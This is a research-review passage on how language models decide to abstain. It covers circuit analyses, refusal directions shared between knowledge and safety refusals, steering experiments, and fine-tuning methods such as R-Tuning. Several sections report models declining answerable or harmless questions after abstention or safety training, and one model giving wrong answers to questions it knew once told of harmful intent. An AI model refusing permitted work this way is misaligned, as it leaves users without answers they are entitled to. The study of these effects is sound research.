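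Nguyen and colleagues' main evidence that the abstention-promoting components are weak comes from amplification. They multiplied the output of each group of components by a factor α, applying the commitment-promoting group to false abstentions and the abstention-promoting group to false commitments. At α = 3 the effects were about equal. False abstentions fell from 32.0% to 21.0%, and false commitments from 29.6% to 19.7%. At α = 1,000, false abstentions nearly disappeared, while false commitments rose back to about 26%. They infer that the commitment-promoting components can drive the decision by themselves and the abstention-promoting ones can't.

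The result at α = 1,000 has a simpler explanation. A factor that large overwhelms everything else in the residual stream, and the network may no longer produce sensible text. Any token outside the set of 17 counts as an answer under the definition of the margin, so a broken model will nearly always appear to answer. In seven of the ten models, the rate of false commitments ended within half a percentage point of its starting value, as it would if almost every output were outside the set. Moderate values of α are more informative, and the two groups look about equally strong at those values.

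The two published case studies of "unsupported commitment" are also weak examples of confabulation. In the multiple sclerosis example, the model offered a reasonable opinion and invented no fact. In the other, Ministral 3B was given a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats. Asked "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?", it replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." This corrects the false premise, which would count as an abstention under the grading instructions of *AbstentionBench*. The numbers also fit the theory poorly, because the 20 largest contributions from the circuit added up to −5.22, and the rest of the network, along with κ, brought the margin up to +1.37.

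### What a small classifier adds

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict whether a question is answerable from the contributions of the circuit's components. Abstaining when it predicted that a question was unanswerable gave an accuracy of 81.4%, 12.2 points more than abstaining whenever the margin was negative. Accuracy here means answering the answerable questions and declining the rest, so a wrong answer to an answerable question still counts as correct. A logistic regression on the same contributions gained 10.6 points. The neural network also improved on the margin in every test on two further benchmarks, by 6.9 points on average, including tests with models of 27 and 35 billion parameters.

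Most of the gain came from abstaining less. False abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%, while false commitments fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5% (by subtraction from the accuracy). If the main problem were that the push to abstain is late and weak, a better policy would mostly need to abstain more.

Part of the gain comes from a better cut-off. On MuSiQue, Llama 8B's margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions well (AUROC 0.875), but the model declined 74% of the answerable ones and its accuracy was 62%. If the margins for each kind of question followed bell curves of equal width, moving the cut-off away from zero would raise accuracy to about 79%. The classifier reached 78.6% on the held-out half of MuSiQue.

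But a new cut-off can't change AUROC, and the classifier raised the mean AUROC from 0.782 to 0.864. A classifier trained on the same number of random components from outside the circuit had almost the same accuracy as the plain margin. The circuit's components therefore contain information about answerability that the model's own decision doesn't fully use.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Their reasoning often showed signs of recognising that a question was unanswerable, but the models had too little confidence in "I don't know" to give it as the final answer. This supports the idea of an unused signal, though the delay occurs across written steps rather than layers.

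### Why abstaining might only look late

The running totals are better evidence of order than the count of components because they don't depend on the two labels. But they measure only how far each component pushes towards the two tokens that compete at the end. An early component could detect that the answer is missing and encode this in a form that only later layers convert into output, in which case its own contribution to the margin would be close to zero.

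Galeone and colleagues found a delay of this kind in Gemma 2 2B. A probe detects invented names from layer 5 of 26, but most of the difference between invented and real names along their direction for cautious opening words built up only in layers 18 to 25. The model made a much more trivial choice just as late: when asked for JSON data, it chose between opening with a brace and opening with a code marker in layers 20 to 25. A network may simply choose its opening words in late layers, whatever the choice is about.

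A rise followed by a fall can also come from the model erasing information it has already used. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes components that write to the residual stream, later components that use what was written, and still later ones that erase it by writing its negative. The first would appear to push strongly towards a token and the last to push against it, even if neither had much effect on the output. In the multiple sclerosis example, such erasure could partly explain the +8.27 from layer 19 and the negative contributions after it. Researchers could check this by measuring how much of layer 19's output remains in the stream at each later layer.

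Another possible cause is a general damping of confidence near the end of the network. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) identified suppression neurons, which lower the probability of a group of related tokens and tend to be active when one of those tokens does come next. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found them most densely in the final layers of every model it examined and suggested that they may adjust the model's confidence. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also places them near the end of OLMo-7B. Damping would lower the margin late in the network whenever an answering token was ahead, which fits the final fall on false commitments. It explains correct abstentions less well, because damping an abstaining token that is already ahead would raise the margin.

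The order may also partly reflect how transformers rank tokens. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) found that transformers fix their top token first, then the second, and so on, even in untrained networks. When a model answers, the best abstaining token is at most a runner-up, so its score should settle later. But this can't explain why the running total favours answering for so long on questions that the model eventually declines. The strongest part of Nguyen and colleagues' evidence is that, on these questions, the components' direct contributions to the output favour an answer first.

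### A late correction can still be a default

"First" has two meanings in this dispute. Nguyen and colleagues use it to mean earlier in the layers. In the default account, it means that the model abstains unless something prevents it, which can be true even if the mechanism for abstaining is in the last few layers.

Suppose a model is asked which sport Michael Batkin plays. Using made-up numbers, say the earlier layers add 3 to the margin for answering because the question calls for a sport, and a "can't answer" feature in a late layer subtracts 6 unless features for a known answer turn it off. For Batkin, the margin rises to +3 and then drops to −3, so the model declines. For Michael Jordan, the feature is off and the margin stays at +3 or more. Declining is the default because it requires no evidence about the person, but it is also a late correction to an earlier push to answer.

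Now suppose a name seems familiar enough to suppress most of the feature, which then subtracts only 2. The total is +1, and the model makes something up. This sum can be described either as a false sign of knowledge overriding abstention, as on the default account, or as a correction that was too weak, in Nguyen and colleagues' terms.

The two studies also used different kinds of question. Batkin is an unfamiliar name, whereas unanswerable questions in the three benchmarks can consist entirely of familiar words, such as "multiple sclerosis" or "data sharing", which would not mark a question as beyond the model's knowledge. If features for familiar topics suppress declining, the default account predicts false commitments on KUQ. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue require the model to compare a question with a text and detect that something is missing. That comparison may finish only in the later layers,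 so abstention could be late for these questions and early for unknown names.

Differences between models are another possible explanation. Galeone and colleagues could steer both Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, but in opposite directions. Llama declined questions about invented places, so they had to steer it towards making up answers, whereas they had to steer Gemma towards declining. Nguyen and colleagues' models also differed in how often they declined. Qwen 9B declined about two-thirds of all questions and Ministral 14B only a little over a third, although half the questions were unanswerable for both. Claude 3.5 Haiku is not among the ten models, and its balance between answering and declining may differ from all of theirs.

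The methods also cover different parts of the network. An MLP sublayer's contribution is the sum of many features, so the +8.27 from layer 19 could be made up of roughly +12 towards answering and −4 towards declining. An attribution graph can separate these, but it doesn't explain the attention patterns, and attention heads make up on average three-quarters of the components in Nguyen and colleagues' circuits. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, while Nguyen and colleagues averaged over thousands of questions and could easily have combined several mechanisms in one result.

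Both studies could be right because their descriptions overlap, but the overlap doesn't show what a model does when it has no evidence either way. None of the ten models was tested in that situation, because every question was either answerable or unanswerable and the gates learned only from the difference between the two.

### An experiment to separate the accounts

A direct test would use one open chat model from which researchers can extract both features and component contributions. They would ask the model the same questions about known and unknown names, and also unanswerable questions about familiar things. For each question, they would set the features for known answers and for unknown names to zero, keep the conversation format, and record the margin.

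| Change | If declining is the default | If guessing is the default |
|---|---|---|
| Remove signs of knowledge and of ignorance | The model declines | The model guesses |
| Remove only signs of knowledge, on a known name | The model declines | The model guesses, unless signs of ignorance appear |
| Remove only signs of ignorance, on an unknown name | The model still declines | The model guesses |

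Researchers would also have to sort the components by the sign of their contribution, so that they no longer discard a constant push to decline as irrelevant. Repeating the test without the conversation labels would show whether the default depends on the format.

Finding which push comes first needs a separate measurement. Researchers could copy the residual stream from an answerable question into its unanswerable twin, one layer at a time, and note where the copy begins to turn an abstention into an answer. They could then copy in the other direction to see where an answer becomes an abstention. Unlike the running totals, this would detect an early signal that later layers turn into words. If the state copied from the unanswerable question carried the decision to decline by halfway through the network, only the wording of the abstention would come late. If it carried that decision only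 in the last fifth, Nguyen and colleagues' order would hold for the decision itself.

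## Whether "I don't know" and "I won't" share a mechanism

A chat model that declines harmful requests already has some way of producing "I'm sorry, but I can't". If one internal direction produces every kind of refusal, the network only has to link its signs of ignorance to that direction to refuse when it doesn't know, and the added complexity lies mainly in deciding when to refuse. If knowledge refusals and safety refusals are separate, training has to build a whole path for each.

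Even a shared direction would not make abstaining simpler than guessing, because pretraining also supplies everything a guess needs.

### Ambiguous, unknown and harmful

Itai and colleagues computed their missing-knowledge direction in Qwen3-4B from 64 pairs of questions that differed in whether a name was real or invented. They computed directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests in the same way, and tested each direction on 128 other pairs.

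All three directions could raise or lower abstention, and adding one also made the model decline questions it should have answered. The effects were concentrated in the middle layers and strongest at layers 17 to 20 of 36. The model already declined every harmful request, so adding the harm direction could only increase refusals of harmless ones. Directions computed from unmatched sets of questions had consistently smaller effects. Itai and colleagues also steered Llama-3.2-3B, using smaller pushes because its unscaled directions were about a tenth as long. The effects there also grew with the strength of the push.

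Steering with the missing-knowledge or harm direction changed how often the model declined all three kinds of question. The ambiguity direction affected questions about invented names but not harmful requests. For example, when asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, the model normally answered that it recalled no such character. When the researchers weakened the harm direction, it named an invented actress, Emily Lacey.

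The cosine similarity between the directions, each taken at its most effective layer, was 0.190 for missing knowledge and harm, 0.163 for ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.092 for ambiguity and harm. The similarity between random directions in this model is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real but small. Ambiguity and harm, the least similar pair, also had the weakest cross-effect.

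The small overlap could still explain part of the cross-effect, because the main results used strong pushes, with vectors of length 16. Such a vector along the harm direction has a component of about 3 (16 × 0.19) along the missing-knowledge direction, and Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects even from small pushes. But most of the vector is perpendicular to the missing-knowledge direction, and that part may influence abstention by another route in later layers.

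### Why the cosines disagree

Other studies report anywhere from almost no overlap to a lot. Son, Kim and colleagues (*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, 2026) found the two directions closely aligned, while Aaliyan (*Two Refusals or One?*) found them nearly at right angles. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026) compared eleven kinds of declining, including declining incomplete requests and requests for things a model can't do. Du and Hu (*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, 2026) compared safety refusal with a signal that a question has no valid answer.

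| Study | Chat models | Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Missing knowledge and harm | 0.19 |
| Son and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B | Missing knowledge and harm | 0.71–0.79, at the layer with most overlap |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 8B | Missing knowledge and harm | 0.05, averaged over layers |
| Aaliyan | Gemma 2 9B | Missing knowledge and harm | 0.12, at one layer |
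| Joad and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | Eleven kinds of declining | Typically 0.4–0.6 |
| Du and Hu | Eleven models | Impossible questions and harm | 0.09 on average |

Gemma 2 9B gave 0.71 in one study and 0.12 in another, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. The choice of questions probably matters more.

Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four questions that share a topic and a format. They had a model write the comparison questions, and gave it an example in which someone asks for the phone number of a character in a novel, a neighbour, the Library of Congress or a building's management office. The direction for missing knowledge runs from the library to the character, and the direction for harm runs from the management office to the neighbour. Both replace an institution with a named person, so they would overlap even in a network that never refused anything.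 Many of the topics, such as forged documents and hacking, also sound risky when the target is invented, so some of the "knowledge" refusals may be partly safety refusals.

They checked for shared wording and found that the two answerable questions in a set resembled each other more than the two refused ones did. This doesn't rule out that both refused questions differ from their answerable versions in the same way, such as institution versus person. They also report that each direction has 92–95% of its length along the line halfway between the two. This follows from the cosine and is less impressive than it sounds, since two directions at right angles would each have 71%.

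The figures from Joad and colleagues have a similar problem. They computed ten of their eleven directions against the same pool of harmless prompts. If three averages are equally far apart, the directions from one to the other two meet at 60 degrees, so their cosine is 0.5 whatever the averages represent. Unrelated kinds of prompt could therefore produce cosines of about 0.4 to 0.6. Du and Hu's low figure also depends on their choice to first remove the 100 dimensions in which answerable questions vary most. Without that step, the average cosine was 0.24 and the highest 0.78.

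### Shared words or a shared decision

Suppose a direction in the model's activations only made "sorry" more likely as the next word. It would appear in every kind of refusal, and adding it would make the model decline more often, but it would play no part in deciding whether to decline. Two kinds of refusal can therefore share a component even if they come from separate decisions that lead to the same phrase.

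Son and colleagues found that, at the final layer, the shared direction makes words such as "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes", "sure" and "certainly" less likely. The difference between the two directions separates words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Because this difference becomes pronounced only in the last layers, Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. But the network must have detected some reason to refuse before committing, so the late difference may concern only how the reply explains the refusal.

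Joad and colleagues found that steering Gemma 2 9B with any of their eleven directions made it decline 92–100% of the prompts it should decline and 93–100% of harmless ones. With refusal rates this high at that steering strength, the directions could hardly differ in how often the model declined, but they did differ in how it declined. For example, the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

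The best evidence that the shared part affects more than wording is in Qwen3-4B's written reasoning. In the Susie Trenton example, the model normally wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall the character. After the researchers weakened the harm direction, it wrote there that she was one of the main characters. A direction that controlled only apologies should not have changed this. However, Itai and colleagues chose this example as one of a few to print, and they did not measure how often the reasoning changes this way.

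Aaliyan's results suggest that the mechanisms are separate. An intervention on Llama 3.1 8B reduced safety refusals from 98% to 16%, but knowledge refusals went from 82% to 88%, a change within the noise. In that model, admitting ignorance evidently didn't depend on the same direction as safety refusals. The two kinds of refusal could still share a later step that the intervention didn't affect.

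A model can have an internal signal that something is wrong with a question, and a way to refuse, without connecting the two. Du and Hu tested questions that break a formal rule, such as asking for the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. A single direction separated impossible from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.939 across eleven models. Yet models often answered anyway, for instance by saying that cot(−540°) is 0. Strengthening the direction made several models point out the problem more often, so later layers can use the signal. Among the replies Du and Hu classified, none to an impossible question was purely a refusal. The link between the signal and the reply seems too weak, which supports the idea that the link is the difficult part. However, recognising an impossible calculation differs from recognising a gap in one's knowledge, because the formal rule alone shows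 that the calculation is impossible.

### Training one kind of refusal

If the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism, training a model on one should also affect the other. Son and colleagues fine-tuned each of their three models on only safety refusals or only knowledge refusals, then tested them on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Further training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
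|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| | Safety | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% |
| | Knowledge | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 45.3% | 30.3% | 24.5% |
| | Safety | 39.5% | 20.6% | 40.0% |
| | Knowledge | 43.8% | 11.0% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 68.2% | 19.6% | 12.2% |
| | Safety | 45.5% | 12.6% | 41.9% |
| | Knowledge | 53.3% | 9.2% | 37.5% |

Safety training made all three models decline far more harmless trivia questions. In Llama, about 96% of the net increase in declined questions replaced right answers, compared with about 76% if answers had been withdrawn at random. Gemma did about as well as random (76% against 78%), and only Qwen did clearly better (37% against 60%). In every model, knowledge training withdrew wrong answers more selectively than safety training did. This is roughly what we would expect if refusals share a mechanism that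 pushes the model to decline, but each reason for declining needs its own detector.

Some of the lost answers may instead reflect damage to the models. Safety training also lowered Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from 71% to 57%, and Llama's from 63% to 57%. Qwen's score hardly changed, so damage is less likely to explain its additional refusals.

Knowledge training also made all three models refuse more harmful requests, and it raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests that merely sound dangerous from 26% to 60%. But *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that making a model more truthful weakened its safety refusals, and attributes the loss to attention heads involved in both hallucination and refusal. Training one kind of refusal can evidently strengthen or weaken the other, depending on the method.

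### Where the harmful-request features come from

Lindsey and colleagues traced a safety refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declined to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. They also studied which connections between features hold across many prompts. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, are active mostly in ordinary text like that used in pretraining. These features feed more general ones that are active when someone asks the Assistant for something harmful, and the general features lead to refusal.

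Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the network many separate categories of harm, and that fine-tuning connects them to a general signal. In support, they report that dictionaries (sets of features like those from a sparse autoencoder) trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. But a dictionary can only learn features that are active in its training text, and ordinary text contains few refusals, so these dictionaries could have missed an ability to refuse that the network already had before fine-tuning.

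*Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), a blog post, reports that some base models learn to decline harmful requests during pretraining. One of its authors added in a comment that Pythia 12B, an older base model, declined 13% of such requests when the prompt looked like a conversation. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen and organise an existing behaviour.

Knowledge refusals could have a similar history, with fine-tuning linking an older familiarity signal to an apology. But even if both kinds of refusal end in the same words, their triggers work in opposite ways in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model complies with a request by default and needs evidence of harm to refuse on safety grounds, whereas its "can't answer" features are active by default in a conversation and make it decline unless evidence of knowledge suppresses them.

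Safety refusals are not uniform either. Across 200 harmful prompts, Lindsey and colleagues found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals, and these features fell loosely into several groups.

### Withholding an answer the model has

A model can also fail to give an answer it knows. In the November 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Purvi Goel and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 129 questions with two answer choices each, and it got them all right. When they first told the model, in one sentence, that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

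A feature that marks the correct choice was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases, so the model had not lost the answers. But the attention heads that normally carry the chosen answer forward often picked up the wrong choice, because a feature for refusing and offering a safer alternative interacted with features for harmful phrases and disturbed the heads' attention. When the researchers counteracted the refusal feature, accuracy recovered to 93%.

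An accuracy of 48.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. A model that reliably identified the right answer and then gave the other one would score near zero. The result looks more like something interfered with how the model selects an answer than like the model deliberately chose the wrong one, though a mix of both across different questions could produce the same average.

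Counteracting a refusal has a different result when the model lacks the answer. In the Michael Batkin example, suppressing the "can't answer" features made the model guess "Chess" or something else, because it had no right answer to recover. Withholding is more complicated in this respect, since the network works out the answer and also interferes with its use, while refusing for lack of knowledge requires only a signal that the answer is missing.

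The base model answered all 129 questions correctly even when the harmful sentence came before them. Goel and colleagues do not establish whether later training created the interference or extended a mechanism the base model already had.

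## Whether abstention is inherited from pretraining or taught in fine-tuning

Selective abstention has three parts: a signal that the network lacks the answer, a way of saying "I don't know", and a link by which the signal triggers those words. Each part could come from pretraining or fine-tuning, and a network can have some without the rest.

The phrase "I don't know" is the easiest part of abstention to explain, since people write it often and a base model has learned it. In the idealised setting of Kalai and colleagues, though, such a model abstains just as often when it has the answer as when it doesn't. The Bielik models recognise unfamiliar names but refused only twice in 2,520 answers, so they seem to have a signal of unfamiliarity that isn't linked to abstaining.

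Fine-tuning can also teach a model to say "I don't know" about things it still knows. One method of unlearning, which aims to make a model forget a subject, is to fine-tune it to give that answer whenever the subject comes up. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) reports that this can produce a high refusal rate while the model retains much of the knowledge.

The Gemma 2 chat model's abstentions are at least partly taught. According to Google's technical report, its developers included fine-tuning examples that encourage hedging and refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. Ferrando and colleagues found features in the base model that steer abstention in the chat model. The base model contributed a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names that fine-tuning could use.

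### What each account predicts for fine-tuning

The default account could be true whether pretraining or fine-tuning set the default. Predictions about fine-tuning follow only from a stronger version, in which a pretrained network is already disposed to decline and fine-tuning merely brings this out. In the strong version of the learned account, fine-tuning builds everything needed for abstention except the words. On a mixed view, pretraining builds a signal of whether the network knows the answer, and fine-tuning links that signal to declining.

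| Question | Default account, strong form | Learned account, strong form | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many examples does abstention need? | Very few, mostly to set the wording | Many, from every subject | Few, because only the link is new |
| Does it spread to new subjects? | Yes, almost everywhere | Little beyond the trained subjects | As far as the signal does |
| Does the model begin to decline questions it can answer? | Rarely, because signs of knowledge already prevent it | Often, on questions that resemble the declined ones | Mostly where the signal is weak |
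| What does further unrelated fine-tuning do? | Little, or the model returns to declining | Abstention fades, and so does the ability to detect ignorance | Abstention fades but the signal remains, so retraining is quick |

These predictions differ in degree, and none of the accounts includes a threshold for how many examples count as few. They differ most clearly in the last row, because it concerns what remains inside the network after the behaviour disappears.

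### How many examples it takes

R-Tuning, a 2024 method, set the pattern for teaching abstention with examples. *Purging the Gray Zone* describes it as training the model to answer "I don't know" to the questions it got wrong and to give the correct answer to the rest. Kapoor and colleagues also argued for training that year in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, presenting evidence that fine-tuning improves how models express uncertainty. Researchers now use R-Tuning mainly as a baseline for newer methods, and more recent studies also examine what such training changes inside the model.

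One approach is to trace abstention back to the training examples behind it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples of an assistant's replies. They then scored every example with an influence function, which estimates how a behaviour would change if one example counted slightly more in training:

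influence of example z = −(gradient of the behaviour) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

A gradient lists how a quantity changes as each weight changes. The matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, and its inverse converts one example's gradient into the shift in weights that example would cause. The behaviour measured was the log-probability of an abstaining reply, averaged over 300 questions that called for one.

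A high-scoring example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply was that a fictional character's number can't be provided. A low-scoring example was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the reply was a confident comparison.

If a few such examples produced the models' abstention, deleting them should weaken it. Luo and colleagues deleted the 1,600 highest-scoring examples, or 2.5% of the data, and retrained from the same starting point. They also tried counting them double, and did the same with the lowest-scoring examples. The effects were weak and sometimes the opposite of what was expected. Keeping the 1,600 questions but replacing the replies with general statements of ignorance had a much larger effect, and the models declined many more of the unanswerable test questions.

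| Model | No change | 1,600 random replies rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Changing one reply in forty can raise abstention by 7 to 21 percentage points. Replies that encouraged answering likewise lowered it. Rewriting 3,200 examples had a larger effect than rewriting 800. These results fit the mixed view and the strong default account better than the idea that a model needs many examples from every subject to learn to abstain.

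The weak effect of deletion is harder to interpret. Thousands of other examples may teach the same thing, so that no 1,600 of them are essential. The base models may already have had some tendency to decline unanswerable questions, or the influence scores may be poor estimates. Knowing how often the base models abstained would help distinguish these explanations, but Luo and colleagues compared each model with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning and did not report base-model rates. In any case, the experiment doesn't identify individual examples that cause abstention.

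### What models learn when they learn to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models, two of them base models, to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. The target for each question was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The models made each prediction before answering and without written reasoning. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

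Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Afterwards the correlation was 0.73, and it improved for every model on every dataset. Part of the gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the untrained models wrote a percentage, while the trained models' confidence came from a linear probe on their activations.

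The trained predictions often tracked something other than accuracy. Yax and colleagues measured how concentrated a model's answers were, which they call output consistency:

consistency = 1 − H/log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, which measures how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives 94% to a wrong option and 2% to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 2%, but its consistency is about 0.79.

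On the medical questions, predictions by one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the wrong answer. On arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test used easy multiplication, and the training questions included harder multiplication and easy addition, so the model had already trained on very similar problems. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on medicine or academic subjects, their predictions again followed consistency more closely.

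Consistency tracking peaked early in training and carried over to every dataset. On the academic and medical questions, accuracy tracking came later. It was nearly perfect on the training questions but did not extend to the new topics. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular questions, as an outside observer could.

The mixed view predicts early learning and wide transfer for a signal that exists before the training. Consistency is a property of the network's own answer, and any network that assigns probabilities to options has it in some form. When Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network, it still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. They suggest that tracking consistency may be the simpler of the two.

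The training changed the network as well as fitting a probe, so the first half of the network could have learned to compute consistency during training, even if it did so quickly. The models also never had the option of declining, so the study is evidence about the signal but not about its link to declining. The signal is the same when a model is consistently wrong as when it is consistently right. If abstention training uses this signal, training on one subject won't teach a model to decline questions that it consistently gets wrong in another.

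### Whether abstention spreads to new subjects

*Purging the Gray Zone* includes a test with one of the larger differences between the training task and the test task. Researchers fine-tuned models to answer or decline general-knowledge questions from memory, then tested them on questions with passages that contained the answer. Without fine-tuning, the model answered 71.2% correctly and 28.8% wrongly. After fine-tuning with R-Tuning, it answered 61.0% correctly, answered 11.8% wrongly and declined about 27%. Declining the same number at random would have removed about 19 points of right answers and 8 points of wrong ones. R-Tuning removed about 10 points of right answers and 17 points of wrong ones, so what the model learned about gaps in its memory also helped it avoid reading mistakes.

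The effect of R-Tuning also carried over to questions that nobody can answer. Llama 3 8B declined 98% of questions about invented things after R-Tuning, compared with 78% when the researchers only told it to abstain if uncertain. On questions with a false premise, the figures were 92% and 50%. But these tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

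Abstention also carries over to new questions in models that process images. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to admit ignorance on one set of image questions became better at separating what they knew from what they didn't on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. However, supervised fine-tuning made the models especially cautious, and they correctly answered fewer questions within their knowledge than with any other method tested.

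Fine-tuning that makes a model abstain more on some kinds of question can make it abstain less on others. *AbstentionBench* compared the base model Llama 3.1 8B with copies of Tülu 3, a chat model built from it, that the developers released after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and a second stage that trained on preferred replies generally made the model better at declining questions with unknown answers or false premises. On questions with missing context, such as a maths problem without one of the numbers it needs, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. *AbstentionBench* suggests that the training data may have contained few examples of this kind.

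The results with Luo and colleagues' rewritten examples followed a similar pattern. They selected the examples for their effect on questions with unknown answers and questions with false premises, and abstention rose most on those two kinds. On questions with missing context, the selected examples often increased abstention less than random ones did.

So abstention generalizes easily from one subject to another but much less reliably from one reason for declining to another. The strong learned account has difficulty explaining the first result, and the strong default account has difficulty explaining the second. The mixed view can explain both if the network has several signals, such as one for missing knowledge and another for missing context, and fine-tuning has to link each to declining.

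### Declining questions the model can answer

Some false abstention can occur under all three accounts, but they differ on where. If the mixed view is right, it should be concentrated where the signal is ambiguous, which *Purging the Gray Zone* calls the gray zone.

The researchers trained a linear probe on 10,000 questions to predict from a model's activations whether it would answer correctly. The probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary. For an activation x, the signed distance from the boundary is

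d(x) = (w · x + b)/‖w‖

where w and b are the probe's learned weights and constant. A large positive d means that the model will probably be right, and a large negative d that it will probably be wrong. When the researchers sorted questions into ten groups by distance, the probe's AUROC in the nearest group was below 0.6, hardly better than chance. R-Tuning includes these questions in its training set, along with lucky guesses and answers marked wrong because of their format.

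Their remedy is to fine-tune only on the quarter of questions farthest from the boundary. They scored the results from 0 to 100, with a high score only if the model both answers what it knows and declines what it doesn't. The table gives scores for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, which also supplied the training questions.

| Training questions | Score |
|---|---|
| Farthest quarter | 77.6 |
| Middle quarter | 74.6 |
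| Nearest quarter | 73.2 |
| R-Tuning, no filtering | 75.0 |
| R-Tuning, only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers in ten attempts | 76.2 |

The ambiguous examples seem to make training worse. The gain over R-Tuning carried over to three other sets of questions in both models, though it was mostly modest, at 0.5 to 5.3 points. The method in the last row comes close to the best result without using the network's activations. That fits the findings of Yax and colleagues, since a filter based on repeated answers also selects for consistency.

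The row for the nearest quarter is the most informative. The probe could barely separate right from wrong answers among these questions, yet training on them produced a model only 4.4 points worse than the best one. If fine-tuning had to build the signal from its examples, examples this poor should have produced a much worse model. A network that already represents the distinction might need only a rough indication of which side should get "I don't know".

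Training on too few examples did more harm. With only the farthest 6.25% of the questions, the score fell to 68.1. The researchers attributed this to having less training data, but those questions were also the most extreme, so few of them resembled the harder decisions the model would face.

Models fine-tuned to abstain can also decline many answerable questions. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that can draw on retrieved documents as well as their own memory. Two models fine-tuned to abstain, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, declined 89.3% and 89.7% of the questions they should decline, up from 35.7% and 57.0% before that training. But they attempted only 43.6% and 42.7% of the answerable questions, while every other model and setting in the comparison attempted at least 78.7%.

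After fine-tuning, the two models' accuracy on the answerable questions they still attempted hardly changed, going from 50.3% to 52.2% in the smaller model and from 60.5% to 57.4% in the larger. It should have risen if they had mainly declined questions they would have got wrong. Fine-tuning had made the models more cautious but not much better at identifying their likely errors. This fits the learned account better, which predicts that declining spreads to whatever resembles the training examples.

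Fine-tuning can even tie abstention to a question's format. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models true-or-false logic problems, then added "Unknown" as a third option. Every problem had a definite answer, but the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had much the same effect. One model's output described using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues also compared base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 4 and concluded that this behavior emerges through instruction tuning, which is training on examples of following instructions.

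They argue that the models abstained on problems they could solve, because accuracy on those problems was about 66% once the third option was removed. But guessing alone would give 50%, and a model that solved a third of the problems and guessed the rest would score about 67%, so much of the abstention may have been justified. The effect of "Cerulean" is better evidence that the models had learned to abstain by choosing a spare option. This habit doesn't extend to every format, since the extra option made little difference on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

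### What later fine-tuning removes

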